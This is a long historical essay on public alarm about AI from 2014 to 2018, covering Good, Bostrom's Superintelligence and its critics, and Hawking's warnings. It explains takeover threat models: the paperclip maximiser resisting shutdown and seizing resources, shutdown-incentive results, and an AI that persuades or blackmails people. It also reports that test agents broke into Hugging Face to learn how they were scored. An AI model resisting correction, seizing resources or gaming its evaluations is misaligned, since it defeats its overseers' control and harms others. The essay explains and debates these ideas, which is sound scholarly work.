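# Public alarm about artificial intelligence, 2014 to 2018: the doomsday headlines and the prominent people behind them

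## The idea of machine takeover before 2014

Between 2014 and 2018, several famous people, including the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk, publicly warned that artificial intelligence might end human dominance on Earth, or end humanity. In 2018 the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger added a more philosophical complaint. Few of these people had done any AI research. Newspapers turned their words into doomsday headlines, and some AI researchers responded with irritation. A worry that had mostly been confined to science fiction and a few small institutes reached a mass audience.

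The central argument for worrying about machine takeover dates from 1965, and a version of the later newspaper coverage appeared in 2009. But until about 2012, no technology looked as if it might make such a takeover possible.

### The terms, and Good's argument

The term "artificial intelligence" (AI) is used loosely. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) defines it as "computational procedures for automated sensing, learning, reasoning, and decision making". This includes chess programs and spam filters, each of which does one kind of task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can do most of the intellectual tasks a person can, and nobody had one in 2014.

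The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", a definition that *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) quotes. In 2002 Bostrom also gave the phrase "existential risk" its usual meaning, a risk of human extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects. A future in which people survive as the well-kept pets of machines would probably fall under the second part of that definition.

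The intelligence explosion, the idea that links AGI to superintelligence, comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who broke codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

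Most of Good's argument is hard to fault, but he had too little basis for saying that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Even if each machine can design a better one, the growth could be small or slow. A reader commenting on Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Singularity* (2009) pointed out that a sequence can rise for ever and still have a finite limit. If the first redesign adds one unit of ability, the next half a unit, the next a quarter, and so on, the total gain never reaches two. Whether there is an explosion depends on whether the machines get better at finding improvements faster than improvements get harder to find. That is an empirical question that nobody could answer in 1965.

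Good also wrote that the machine would be the last necessary invention only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that writers usually leave this clause out, and the quotation site organism.earth does end the sentence just before it. The clause is an early statement of what people now call the control problem, the question of how anyone could keep a system more capable than themselves doing what they want, though Good suggested only that the machine itself might provide the answer.

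Good was not an alarmist when he wrote this. The paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that somebody would do so within the twentieth century, which did not happen. His guess that the method would be "vast artificial neural circuitry" looks much better. In 1960 he had assessed the Perceptron, an early neural network, for IBM and concluded that such networks were as likely as ordinary programming to lead to an intelligent machine. He had changed his mind about the outcome by 1998, when he wrote in a biographical note that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would stop anyone from preventing a takeover. He never read the note out, and his assistant later gave it to Barrat.

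### Warnings from Butler to Joy

The idea that machines might end up in charge is much older than Good's work. In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, The Press in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the future novelist Samuel Butler under the name "Cellarius". Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that evolved far faster than animals, with people doing the breeding. In time, he wrote, people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, looked after and quite possibly happier. In his account, the machines gain ground without rebelling, because more people every day spend their lives tending them. Butler ended by demanding the destruction of every machine, and added that if anyone thought this impossible, the servitude had already begun. It is hard to know how far he was joking. He returned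 to the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which *Mocking AI Panic* describes as a satire.

Turing had *Erewhon* in mind when he gave his 1951 talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on The '51 Society, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He argued that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and went on to say that "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). Elsewhere he called the prospect remote, though "not astronomically remote", and thought that if it came, it would come within a thousand years.

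The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), was more specific, and his version has held up best. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began with an existing draughts program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He argued that this disproved the common reassurance that nothing comes out of a machine except what somebody put in. He also argued that a machine could be dangerous just by being faster than people, even if it was no cleverer, because the harm would be done by the time its owners understood what it was doing.

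Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner may go bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In his military example, a machine trained on war games whose rules for victory differ from what the country really wants could win on points at the cost of national survival. He advised making certain, before starting such a machine, that the goal people have given it is "the purpose which we really desire". A badly stated goal and a machine nobody can stop in time are enough to cause the bottle factory's failure, even if the machine has no malice or consciousness. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) later based a much longer argument on the same gap between the goal a machine is given and what people want.

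After Wiener and Good, writers on the subject drifted towards prophecy. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" for the moment when smarter-than-human machines would end the human era, and he listed human extinction among the possible results. The inventor Ray Kurzweil welcomed the same prospect and predicted it for 2045. The astronomer Martin Rees, in *Our Final Century*, placed both men "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". Burden and colleagues think Rees's doubts reasonable, since none of these writers had a formal theory or any observations to support such large claims.

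The nearest precedent for the events of 2014 is Bill Joy's warning in 2000. Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and was well known in the industry but not for AI. Joy (2000), in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, traced his unease to meeting Kurzweil, an enthusiast for the technology, in the autumn of 1998. *Wired*, a magazine with a large readership, put the essay on its cover, with a warning that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were "threatening to make humans an endangered species". Dixon (2000), in *A Warning from Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems*, describes him as the front man for the issue, a technologist who was prepared to consider voluntarily giving up whole lines of research.

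### The Asilomar panel of 2008–09

By 2008 some AI researchers felt they had to respond. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. He set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and co-chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 people, nearly all of them established AI researchers. They worked by email and telephone for some months and met in late February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Horvitz and Selman chose the place partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA research, which involves splicing genes from one organism into another.

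One of the three subgroups considered loss of control and was not very worried. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a singularity, and people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The subgroup suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. Still, the panelists agreed that more research into checking what complex systems might do would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study its likelihood properly. The other subgroups worried about nearer-term problems, such as malicious software that learns about its victims, privacy, and who pays when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake.

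The gradual pace of the work was one reason for the calm. The biologists of 1975 had suddenly gained a new power, whereas the chairs described AI as a field of "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" whose scientists openly admitted to being a little disappointed by that progress.

The panel was not unanimous. One member, David McAllester, told Fortnow that machines would certainly outthink people eventually, and might do so within a couple of decades. Before then, he expected computers that people could easily converse with, which now exist, and then a computer that repeatedly improves itself, as in Good's intelligence explosion.

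The public learned of the meeting from The New York Times, which ran *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) on its front page at the end of July 2009, before the chairs had published any findings. The article opens with a robot that can find a socket and recharge itself, computer viruses that nobody can stop, and armed drones. The caption under the robot's picture reads "Servant now, master later?" Several paragraphs down, the article reports that the researchers "generally discounted the possibility of highly centralized superintelligences" and were worried about crime, jobs and weapons. Tom Mitchell, a panelist from Carnegie Mellon University, said the meeting had made him want to speak out, chiefly about the amount of personal data that companies and others were collecting. Nothing in the article is false, as far as it can be checked against the chairs' interim report of August.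 But the panel had wanted to calm people down, and its meeting led to a doomsday headline, meaning one that presents AI as a threat to human survival or control, whatever the article beneath it contains. Fortnow, who knew several of the panelists, thought the piece read a bit like bad science fiction.

In 2014 Horvitz persuaded Stanford University to host a hundred-year study of AI's effects, with a report every five years. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) still expected that adopting useful AI too slowly, in medicine for example, would do more harm than the outcomes people feared. But he included loss of control in the list of topics, arguing that anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted".

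### What changed from 2012

About five years after Asilomar, Selman gave a talk on how the mood had shifted. In his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field over-hyped. Since then, he said, "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be speeding up sharply. His main reason was that machine perception had begun to work. For fifty years researchers had written planning and reasoning programs that relied on a description of the world that no other system could supply. Even Stanley, the driverless car that won a famous desert race in 2005, drove "blind", as Selman put it. Once machines could see and hear tolerably well, researchers could use techniques that had been shelved for decades.

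The cause was deep learning, which means training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. A neural network is a web of simple computing units whose connections strengthen or weaken as it processes examples. The core ideas dated from the 1980s, and many researchers had given up on them. The networks turned out to need several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered such a network in ImageNet, the leading image-recognition contest. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with about 26% for the best rival, in a contest where gains had usually been small. Selman noted that the field had not seen this coming. That is a reason to be careful with experts' reassurances about the pace of progress, including the panel's.

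Investment quickly followed, and Selman described the commercial interest from Google, Facebook and the Chinese search company Baidu as larger than anything the field had known. Burden and colleagues report that the computing power used to train the leading systems had doubled about every two years for half a century, then began doubling every few months. The estimates they give for the years just after 2012 range from 3.4 to 5.7 months. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that had very few products and whose founders said openly that they meant to build AGI. Press estimates of the price ranged from $400 million to $650 million.

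None of this amounted to AGI. Selman's list of open problems included a sentence about a large ball that crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". A child knows that "it" refers to the table, but Selman still considered it an important unknown whether a computer could be made to know this. More of his colleagues now saw human-level AI approaching, but they did not agree on what to do.

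### The institutes

A few organisations had been working on the risk already, most of them since before the networks took off.

| Institute | Founded | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Berkeley | 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence | Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded it to build advanced AI; it turned to the problem of making such a system safe |
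| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2005 | Bostrom's university centre for large questions about humanity's prospects, AI among them; Oxford closed it in April 2024 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | 2012 | A university centre for the study of risks that could end or cripple civilisation, especially those from new technology |
| Future of Life Institute, Boston area | March 2014 | The cosmologist Max Tegmark and four others founded it to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, through conferences, grants and open letters |

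These institutes were tiny compared with the companies. In 2011 the Singularity Institute's offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype, co-founded both the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute. Martin Rees, the astronomer who had described Vinge and Kurzweil as being on the visionary fringe, also co-founded the Cambridge centre.

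## Nick Bostrom's book Superintelligence and the case against it

Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* came out in the summer of 2014. Many famous people then summarized its argument in a sentence or two. Their summaries tend to sound like a film plot because they include its conclusion but not the reasoning behind it.

Bostrom had already published several of those steps. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), the first post in a philosophy blog's series on the book, finds that the book treats machine goals in much the same way as an earlier article, evidently Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a long New Yorker profile of Bostrom, did not think the book was meant to be deeply original. He saw its contribution as applying the methods of analytic philosophy to "a messy corpus of ideas" from the margins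 of academic life.

### The argument in five steps

1. Superintelligence is possible. Brains consist of ordinary matter and they think, so a machine could presumably think too, and no known law of physics puts the ceiling at human ability.
2. It may arrive fast. A machine that is good at AI research could help to redesign itself, as in Good's intelligence explosion, and electronic hardware runs far faster than a brain. Bostrom did not rule out a slow transition, but he thought people should take a fast or moderate one seriously.
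3. Intelligence and goals can vary independently. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis: in principle, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.
4. Very different final goals give a system the same reasons to stay running and to gain resources. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
5. So a superintelligent system with slightly wrong goals could displace people, even if it had no ill will towards them.

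Critics often confused the claim that AI would improve fast with the claim that it would arrive soon. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, pointed out in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* that he and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. They wanted safety work to start early because they thought it would take several decades.

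The orthogonality thesis depends on a narrow meaning of "intelligence". Bostrom uses the word for skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He argues that a machine with these skills need not be good. Even if there are moral facts that any fully rational being would obey, the machine could be superb at planning and still lack the ability to grasp them. The thesis only concerns what is possible, but Bostrom also guessed that a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would likely be easier to build into a machine than human values.

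Bostrom illustrates instrumental convergence with five things that help with almost any long-term goal: surviving, keeping the goal unchanged, thinking better, having better technology, and having more resources. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had earlier called tendencies of this kind "basic AI drives". Bostrom found the word "drive" misleading. He noted that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, but people with all sorts of goals do it because not doing it would get in the way.

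### The paperclip example

Bostrom's best-known illustration is a system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose a factory owner installs one. It starts by ordering wire and scheduling the machines, and after some rounds of redesign it is better than any person at planning and engineering (steps 1 and 2). By then it could explain exactly why the owner wanted paperclips and how few would have been enough, but its only goal is still to make as many as possible, so this knowledge does not change what it does (step 3). Switching it off or giving it a different goal would mean fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to prevent both. It also has a reason to obtain more metal, energy and computers (step 4). People might interfere, and their bodies are usable matter. Muehlhauser quotes Yudkowsky's summary that the AI neither loves you nor hates you, but "you are made of atoms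 it can use for something else". In the version Burden and colleagues tell, the system turns the Earth and its inhabitants into a giant paperclip factory (step 5).

An obvious fix is to give the system a smaller goal. In a footnote, Bostrom considers a system that has to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it still can't be certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. Suppose it puts the probability of success at 99.9%, and another inspection would raise that to 99.99%. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the inspection adds 0.0009 to the expected score, while stopping adds nothing. The next inspection adds less, but still something, so the system keeps inspecting, and keeps acquiring equipment to inspect with, as long as using resources doesn't lower its score. A penalty for each inspection would eventually stop it, but someone would have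 to set the penalty correctly.

An off switch raises a similar problem. Burden and colleagues describe a result by Soares and others about how much value a system should place on letting people shut it down. If the value is too low, the system resists shutdown. If it is too high, the system has a reason to make its overseers shut it down. If the system is exactly indifferent, it has a reason to take a large gamble and then force a shutdown unless the result is very good.

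The weakest part of this argument is probably its assumption that the system maximises something. Current programs learn by maximising a reward or minimising an error during training, but people, the most generally intelligent beings known, do not obviously maximise anything. Burden and colleagues consider it unclear whether a generally intelligent machine would. Bostrom also admitted that his reasoning about resources is less clear when a system faces rivals of similar power.

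### How an academic book reached a mass audience

Bostrom says in an interview, *Letter from Utopia*, that one of his aims was to draw attention to the idea that if AI research achieved its original ambition, that would arguably be the most important event in human history. *Superintelligence* became a New York Times best-seller, although the online version of Khatchadourian's 2015 New Yorker profile, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, calls it a "dense meditation on artificial intelligence". Bill Gates and Musk praised it. According to Khatchadourian, the philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit received it as an important work, and Bostrom's supporters compared it to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about pesticides, which helped start the environmental movement.

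The book's vocabulary also spread. Every year the website Edge.org put one question to a large group of public intellectuals, and in 2015 it asked what they thought about machines that think. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015) counts nearly 200 replies and quotes the prompt. The prompt mentioned superintelligence, along with Bostrom's name, in the same paragraph as Hawking's warning. Brooks and Pinker made two of the best-known objections to the argument in their replies.

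Some people who built the technology were unhappy with the book's standing. *Review of Superintelligence* (2016), by a machine-learning researcher, complains that the public had come to equate machine learning with AI and so assumed the book was about machine learning. Bostrom was a philosopher with no background in that field, yet people "quoted as gospel" what he wrote. The complaint describes the coverage fairly. Bostrom's argument concerns what any sufficiently capable system might do, and barely addresses the image classifiers of 2014.

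Many people who never opened the book met its argument on *Wait But Why*, Tim Urban's illustrated blog. In early 2015 Urban published a two-part essay there called *The AI Revolution*, whose second part was subtitled "Our Immortality or Extinction". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *The AI Revolution*, reported that readers had shared the first part 22,000 times by the day the second appeared. It predicted that the essays would become the standard popular introduction to the subject, with Bostrom's book as the longer counterpart. Guan (2015), in a post titled *Wait But Why* on the Future of Life Institute's website, recommended them as "a perfect primer for the layperson". Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, lists both Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who later quarrelled over AI, among the blog's fans.

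Urban made the argument more vivid but less careful. In Kottke's (2015) summary, *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, engineers give a machine at the level of a "human village idiot" the goal of improving its own intelligence. Once it reaches Einstein's level, it finds the work easier, makes a bigger leap, and soon surpasses everyone. In Bostrom's version nobody has to give the machine this goal, since becoming cleverer helps with most goals. Urban also assumes, as Good did, that the gains would not peter out.

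### Whether there is plenty of time

In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought that with spectacular luck there might be AI with "the intentionality of a lizard" within 30 years. The Roomba vacuum cleaner, made by his company iRobot, was perhaps the most purposeful robot in the world at the time, but it had no concept of people or houses. It circled over a dirty patch until its sensors stopped detecting the sound of grit.

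Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, argued that people overestimate AI because they judge machines as they judge people. When a person does something well, observers can safely assume related abilities, but they wrongly assume the same of a machine. A program that correctly labelled a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy could not locate the baby in the picture, so it would not help a robot pick the baby up. It might well give the same label to a collage of baby parts. Chess programs could beat any human player, but they could not explain a move or teach the game. Brooks compared inferring runaway AI from such feats to seeing a better petrol engine and expecting a warp drive.

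This was good advice about the programs of 2014, but it is weaker as a forecast. Brooks cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950, in which experts did no better than amateurs and the most common prediction was always 15 to 25 years away. He concluded that nobody knows when it will arrive, which also undermines his own confidence that it would take centuries.

Five years later, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook, gave the usual reply to the timing objection. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, Russell argues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. When to start depends on how long the solution takes as well as on how far away the problem is. This reply works against Brooks if the solution takes decades,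 but waiting a while would be reasonable if AI were centuries away.

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker made a better version of the timing objection by aiming it at the speed of the transition. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) considered a system so good at one of its goals that it tramples on the others, which is the paperclip problem. He thought this could happen only if AI arrived faster than engineers could design safeguards. Since progress was "hype-defyingly slow", engineers would get feedback at every stage, as the designers of table saws and food processors had. Russell answers that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out what could go wrong, so it makes no sense to cite that culture as a reason for them to keep quiet. He is right, but his answer does not show that gradual correction would fail. That conclusion requires either a fast takeoff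 or a system that behaves well until its designers can no longer correct it.

### Whether a machine could want anything

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in October 2014 and rejected its basic premise. Computers, he wrote, have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard, 2014, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*). The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that he compared computation to money, which exists only because people treat certain objects as money, whereas mountains exist whatever anyone thinks of them. In his view, a machine's circuits count as computing only because conscious people interpret them that way. He allowed that a person might program robots to kill everyone in sight, and that someone might one day build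 a conscious artificial brain. But he argued that a computer would need real malice to set out to destroy humanity for reasons of its own, and that real malice requires consciousness.

Bill Hibbard, who had written on AI safety himself, replied that Searle had it backwards, because the danger lies in what a machine does. A self-driving car can kill a pedestrian without any inner life, which is why Google worked so hard to make its cars safe. Russell had made the same point in a passage that FHI, Bostrom's institute, quoted as a description of its own position. He wrote that the main worry is how good a machine is at making decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". This reply seems decisive, because a machine could cover the Earth with a paperclip factory even if Searle were right about consciousness. Bostrom had even allowed for a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a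 belief or a desire.

Pinker's objection is subtler, and he accepted more of Bostrom's argument than he seems to have noticed. He wrote that stories about AI takeovers project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In his view, the wish to dominate comes from natural selection acting on a particular species of primate, and a machine has no such history. His line "Being smart is not the same as wanting something" restates the orthogonality thesis in plainer words. But Pinker left out instrumental convergence. A machine with no urge to dominate may still have a reason to avoid being switched off, since, as Russell puts it, "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead". Russell makes the same reply to Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, who often said that machines would have no self-preservation instinct unless someone built one in.

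Brooks attacked orthogonality directly. He thought that any program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would have to understand that it was causing people problems. Russell agrees that it might understand this perfectly well, but argues that these would not count as problems for the machine, because they concern things that people left out of its goal. Likewise, becoming a better driver does not make a self-driving car refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

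These replies answer critics who think the argument requires malice or consciousness. They do less to show that a capable machine would pursue one goal without limit. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin points out that Bostrom's case needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and asks whether the existing accounts can support it. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made a less formal objection in a 2016 talk, saying that the smartest person he had ever met was a roommate who did nothing but smoke cannabis and play *World of Warcraft*. In its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), MIRI concedes that people are not maximisers and that engineers might therefore be able to build machines with limited ambitions. But it expects companies to make more money from systems that solve more problems, and adds that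 maximising is easier to specify than laziness. This makes the danger depend partly on what companies choose to build, which is a more modest and believable claim than most of the headlines made.

### Whether clever people are easy to fool

Cegłowski gave his talk in Zagreb and published the text on Idle Words in 2016 as *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. One of his two sets of objections concerns the argument itself. He argued that Stephen Hawking could not talk his cat into a cat carrier, so a brilliant mind on a server might not be able to persuade people either. He also argued that AI's successes came from pouring huge amounts of data into fairly simple networks, so there was no obvious part that a machine could keep improving. MIRI replied that people are much easier to persuade, hire or blackmail than cats are, and that a machine could do this with just an internet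 connection. In response to the point about data and simple networks, it said that the case for starting research did not depend on smarter-than-human AI being close.

Cegłowski's other objections, which made the talk famous, concern the people who believe the argument. He asked the audience to imagine that strangers in robes, from a remote compound, come to the door and prove that a UFO is on its way. You may be unable to find the flaw in their proof, but the robes and the compound are good reasons not to get involved. Cegłowski saw similar warning signs in Silicon Valley. The idea flatters clever programmers because it makes the universe depend on their skill, and he said the industry was full of rich men who thought they were Batman. He quoted a passage in which Bostrom represents the happiness of one future life as a teardrop and calculates that all the tears would refill the Earth's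 oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. Next to that, malaria and poverty hardly register. He called the whole thing a religion for people who would be embarrassed to have one, and counted four ways in which believers could hope to live for ever.

Cegłowski's talk is very funny, and people still share it. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended it in June 2026. The talk seems accurate as a description of some believers, but it cannot settle whether they are wrong. MIRI answered that someone who bet against the Wright brothers because most people who think they can fly are deluded would have lost the money. A test that rejects every strange idea will also reject the true ones. Cegłowski's warning signs are a reason to check the five steps of the argument more carefully than its admirers did.

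He also thought the obsession distracted people from existing harms, such as surveillance, and from the ways people could use AI to exploit one another. MIRI guessed that attention to one kind of danger would draw attention to the others. Neither offered evidence for their claim.

### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) found that, as of the end of November 2025, nobody had observed the crucial steps in the argument: sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness and lethal misalignment, meaning a fatal mismatch between a system's goals and people's. Experiments in self-improvement had produced modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two, and human researchers had devised every major advance in design. He also noted that AI models flatter their users even at the expense of the facts, which he thought was very different from the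 cold pursuit of a goal. This last point is weaker than it looks, because a system that has learned to seek approval would flatter people whatever its other goals.

A year later, much of this is out of date. AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, chose experiments more efficiently than human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Machines are now doing part of the work that Good's argument requires, though this is not yet an intelligence explosion. The forecasts of slow progress have held up worst. AI has settled famous open problems in mathematics only twelve years after Brooks hoped for AI with the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years. His distinction between performance and competence has held up better, since even the best models still make mistakes on picture questions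 that people find easy.

There is also some evidence for instrumental convergence. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. That information was useful for their task, much as one would expect from Bostrom's second thesis. Whether the agents were conscious or had an alpha male's temperament made no difference. Their behavior still falls far short of seeking unlimited resources, and the displacement of people remains a prediction.

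## Stephen Hawking's warnings of 2014

In 2014 Stephen Hawking was probably the most famous scientist alive, known for his work on black holes, *A Brief History of Time*, and the computer voice he used because he could no longer speak. He did no AI research, but that spring he and three colleagues published a careful article about the risks of AI. Few people took much notice. In December he told the BBC roughly the same thing in a few sentences, and newspapers around the world reported it.

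### The article of April and May

Hawking wrote the article with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Nobel-winning MIT physicist Frank Wilczek, and Max Tegmark, who had just co-founded the Future of Life Institute. According to Singularity Weblog's *The Hawking Fallacy Argued, A Personal Opinion*, the Huffington Post published it on 19 April as *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*. The British newspaper The Independent ran it on 1 May as *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'*. *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film then in cinemas, starred Johnny Depp as a rogue AI.

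Hawking and his co-authors wrote that the film made it tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, and that doing so might be "our worst mistake in history". They described self-driving cars, Siri and the computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as early products of an extremely well-funded race. They argued that no law of physics prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a brain does. Citing Good's argument that machines could keep improving their own design, they called an "explosive transition" possible but gave no date. They said AI's short-term effects would depend on who controlled it, and its long-term effects on "whether it can be controlled at all".

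In the comparison that people remember, Hawking and his co-authors imagined a superior alien civilisation sending a message that it would arrive in a few decades. Nobody would reply, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on", yet they thought this was more or less how people were treating AI. The comparison makes a fair point about preparation, since a few decades' notice is a reason to start work. But it also assumes that superior AI is coming, which sceptics disputed and no message had confirmed. People also have a say in how they build AI, which they would not have with aliens.

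Hawking and his colleagues asked for very little in the article. They complained that hardly anyone did serious research on these questions outside four non-profit institutes, which they named, and urged everyone to ask what they could do now to improve the odds. They did not call for a ban or a slowdown. Some of them had ties to the institutes they recommended. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of one, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to a notice by Moss (2014) for Cambridge's philosophy faculty. Tegmark had helped found another. The Independent's notes on the authors mentioned neither connection.

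The news agency UPI's report on the article, Haynes's *Stephen Hawking says threat of artificial intelligence a real concern* (2014), was fairly accurate. Other coverage was less accurate. The science site io9 used the headline *Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'*, although the authors meant that dismissing AI could be the mistake. Rougeau's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* presented a phone assistant as the threat.

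Andrew Leonard made the same mistake as io9 in Salon's *Stephen Hawking freaks out about artificial intelligence* (2014), and added that the warning was notable "entirely" because it came from Hawking. This was unfair to Russell, who had co-written the field's leading textbook. Leonard had a better objection to the evidence, which was that Google's cars owed more to cheap sensors and fast data processing than to any progress towards a thinking machine.

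The bioethics site BioEdge thought the article had received only "modest attention", considering that two major outlets had published it. Symons, in BioEdge's *What's the big deal with artificial intelligence?*, quotes James Hamblin of The Atlantic, who said he already had "a hundred thousand things" to be concerned about and wondered whether he seriously needed to add a singularity. Hawking warned again in June, calling AI a "real danger" on John Oliver's comedy programme, as Matyszczyk (2014) reported in *Stephen Hawking* for the technology site CNET.

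### A few sentences to the BBC

On 2 December 2014 Hawking met reporters in London for the launch of a new communication system that Intel had built for him. Part of it came from SwiftKey, a British company whose phone keyboard predicts the next word. Rory Cellan-Jones, the BBC's technology correspondent, wrote in *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?* that he had asked Hawking about AI because of SwiftKey's work. The interview also covered online privacy, terrorism and Hawking's refusal to swap his robotic voice for a more natural one. According to *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, a press report on the Oxford Martin School's site, Hawking also listed nuclear war, global warming and engineered viruses as threats to humanity at the launch, and recommended colonies in space.

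Ingham and Mollard's *Artificial intelligence* (2014), a report for the news agency AFP, quotes most of his answer. Hawking first said that the "primitive forms" of AI people already had were very useful. He then gave his famous warning, introduced by "But I think", that developing "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". Once people had developed it, he said, it would take off on its own and redesign itself faster and faster. The BBC also quoted him as saying that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete and "would be superseded".

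This is a brief version of Good's argument. By "full" AI Hawking evidently meant AGI or something beyond it. According to the spring article, success in creating AI might be the last event in human history "unless we learn how to avoid the risks", but every printed version of the answer lacks that condition. Without it, a case for funding research sounds like a prophecy. Some of the simplification was therefore Hawking's own, though his brevity was understandable, since he was still looking forward to a system that would let him write faster.

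The BBC headlined its story *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. It wrote in the opening sentence that efforts to create thinking machines "pose a threat to our very existence", which was more certain than Hawking's own warning, where he had said "could". His praise for existing AI appeared several paragraphs later.

Other outlets followed within a day or two. The headline on the Associated Press report (2014) was nearly the same as the BBC's. China Daily's *Artificial intelligence 'could end human race'* (2014) reprinted AFP's copy. The technology site The Register chose *Hawking: RISE of the MACHINES could DESTROY HUMANITY* (2014), and The Independent chose *Stephen Hawking: AI could be the end of humanity*. In the American magazine Entrepreneur, Zipkin's *Stephen Hawking: Artificial Intelligence Could 'End the Human Race'* put quotation marks around a phrase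 he had not quite used. The texts under these headlines varied more:

| Outlet | Praise for existing AI | The AI he feared | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
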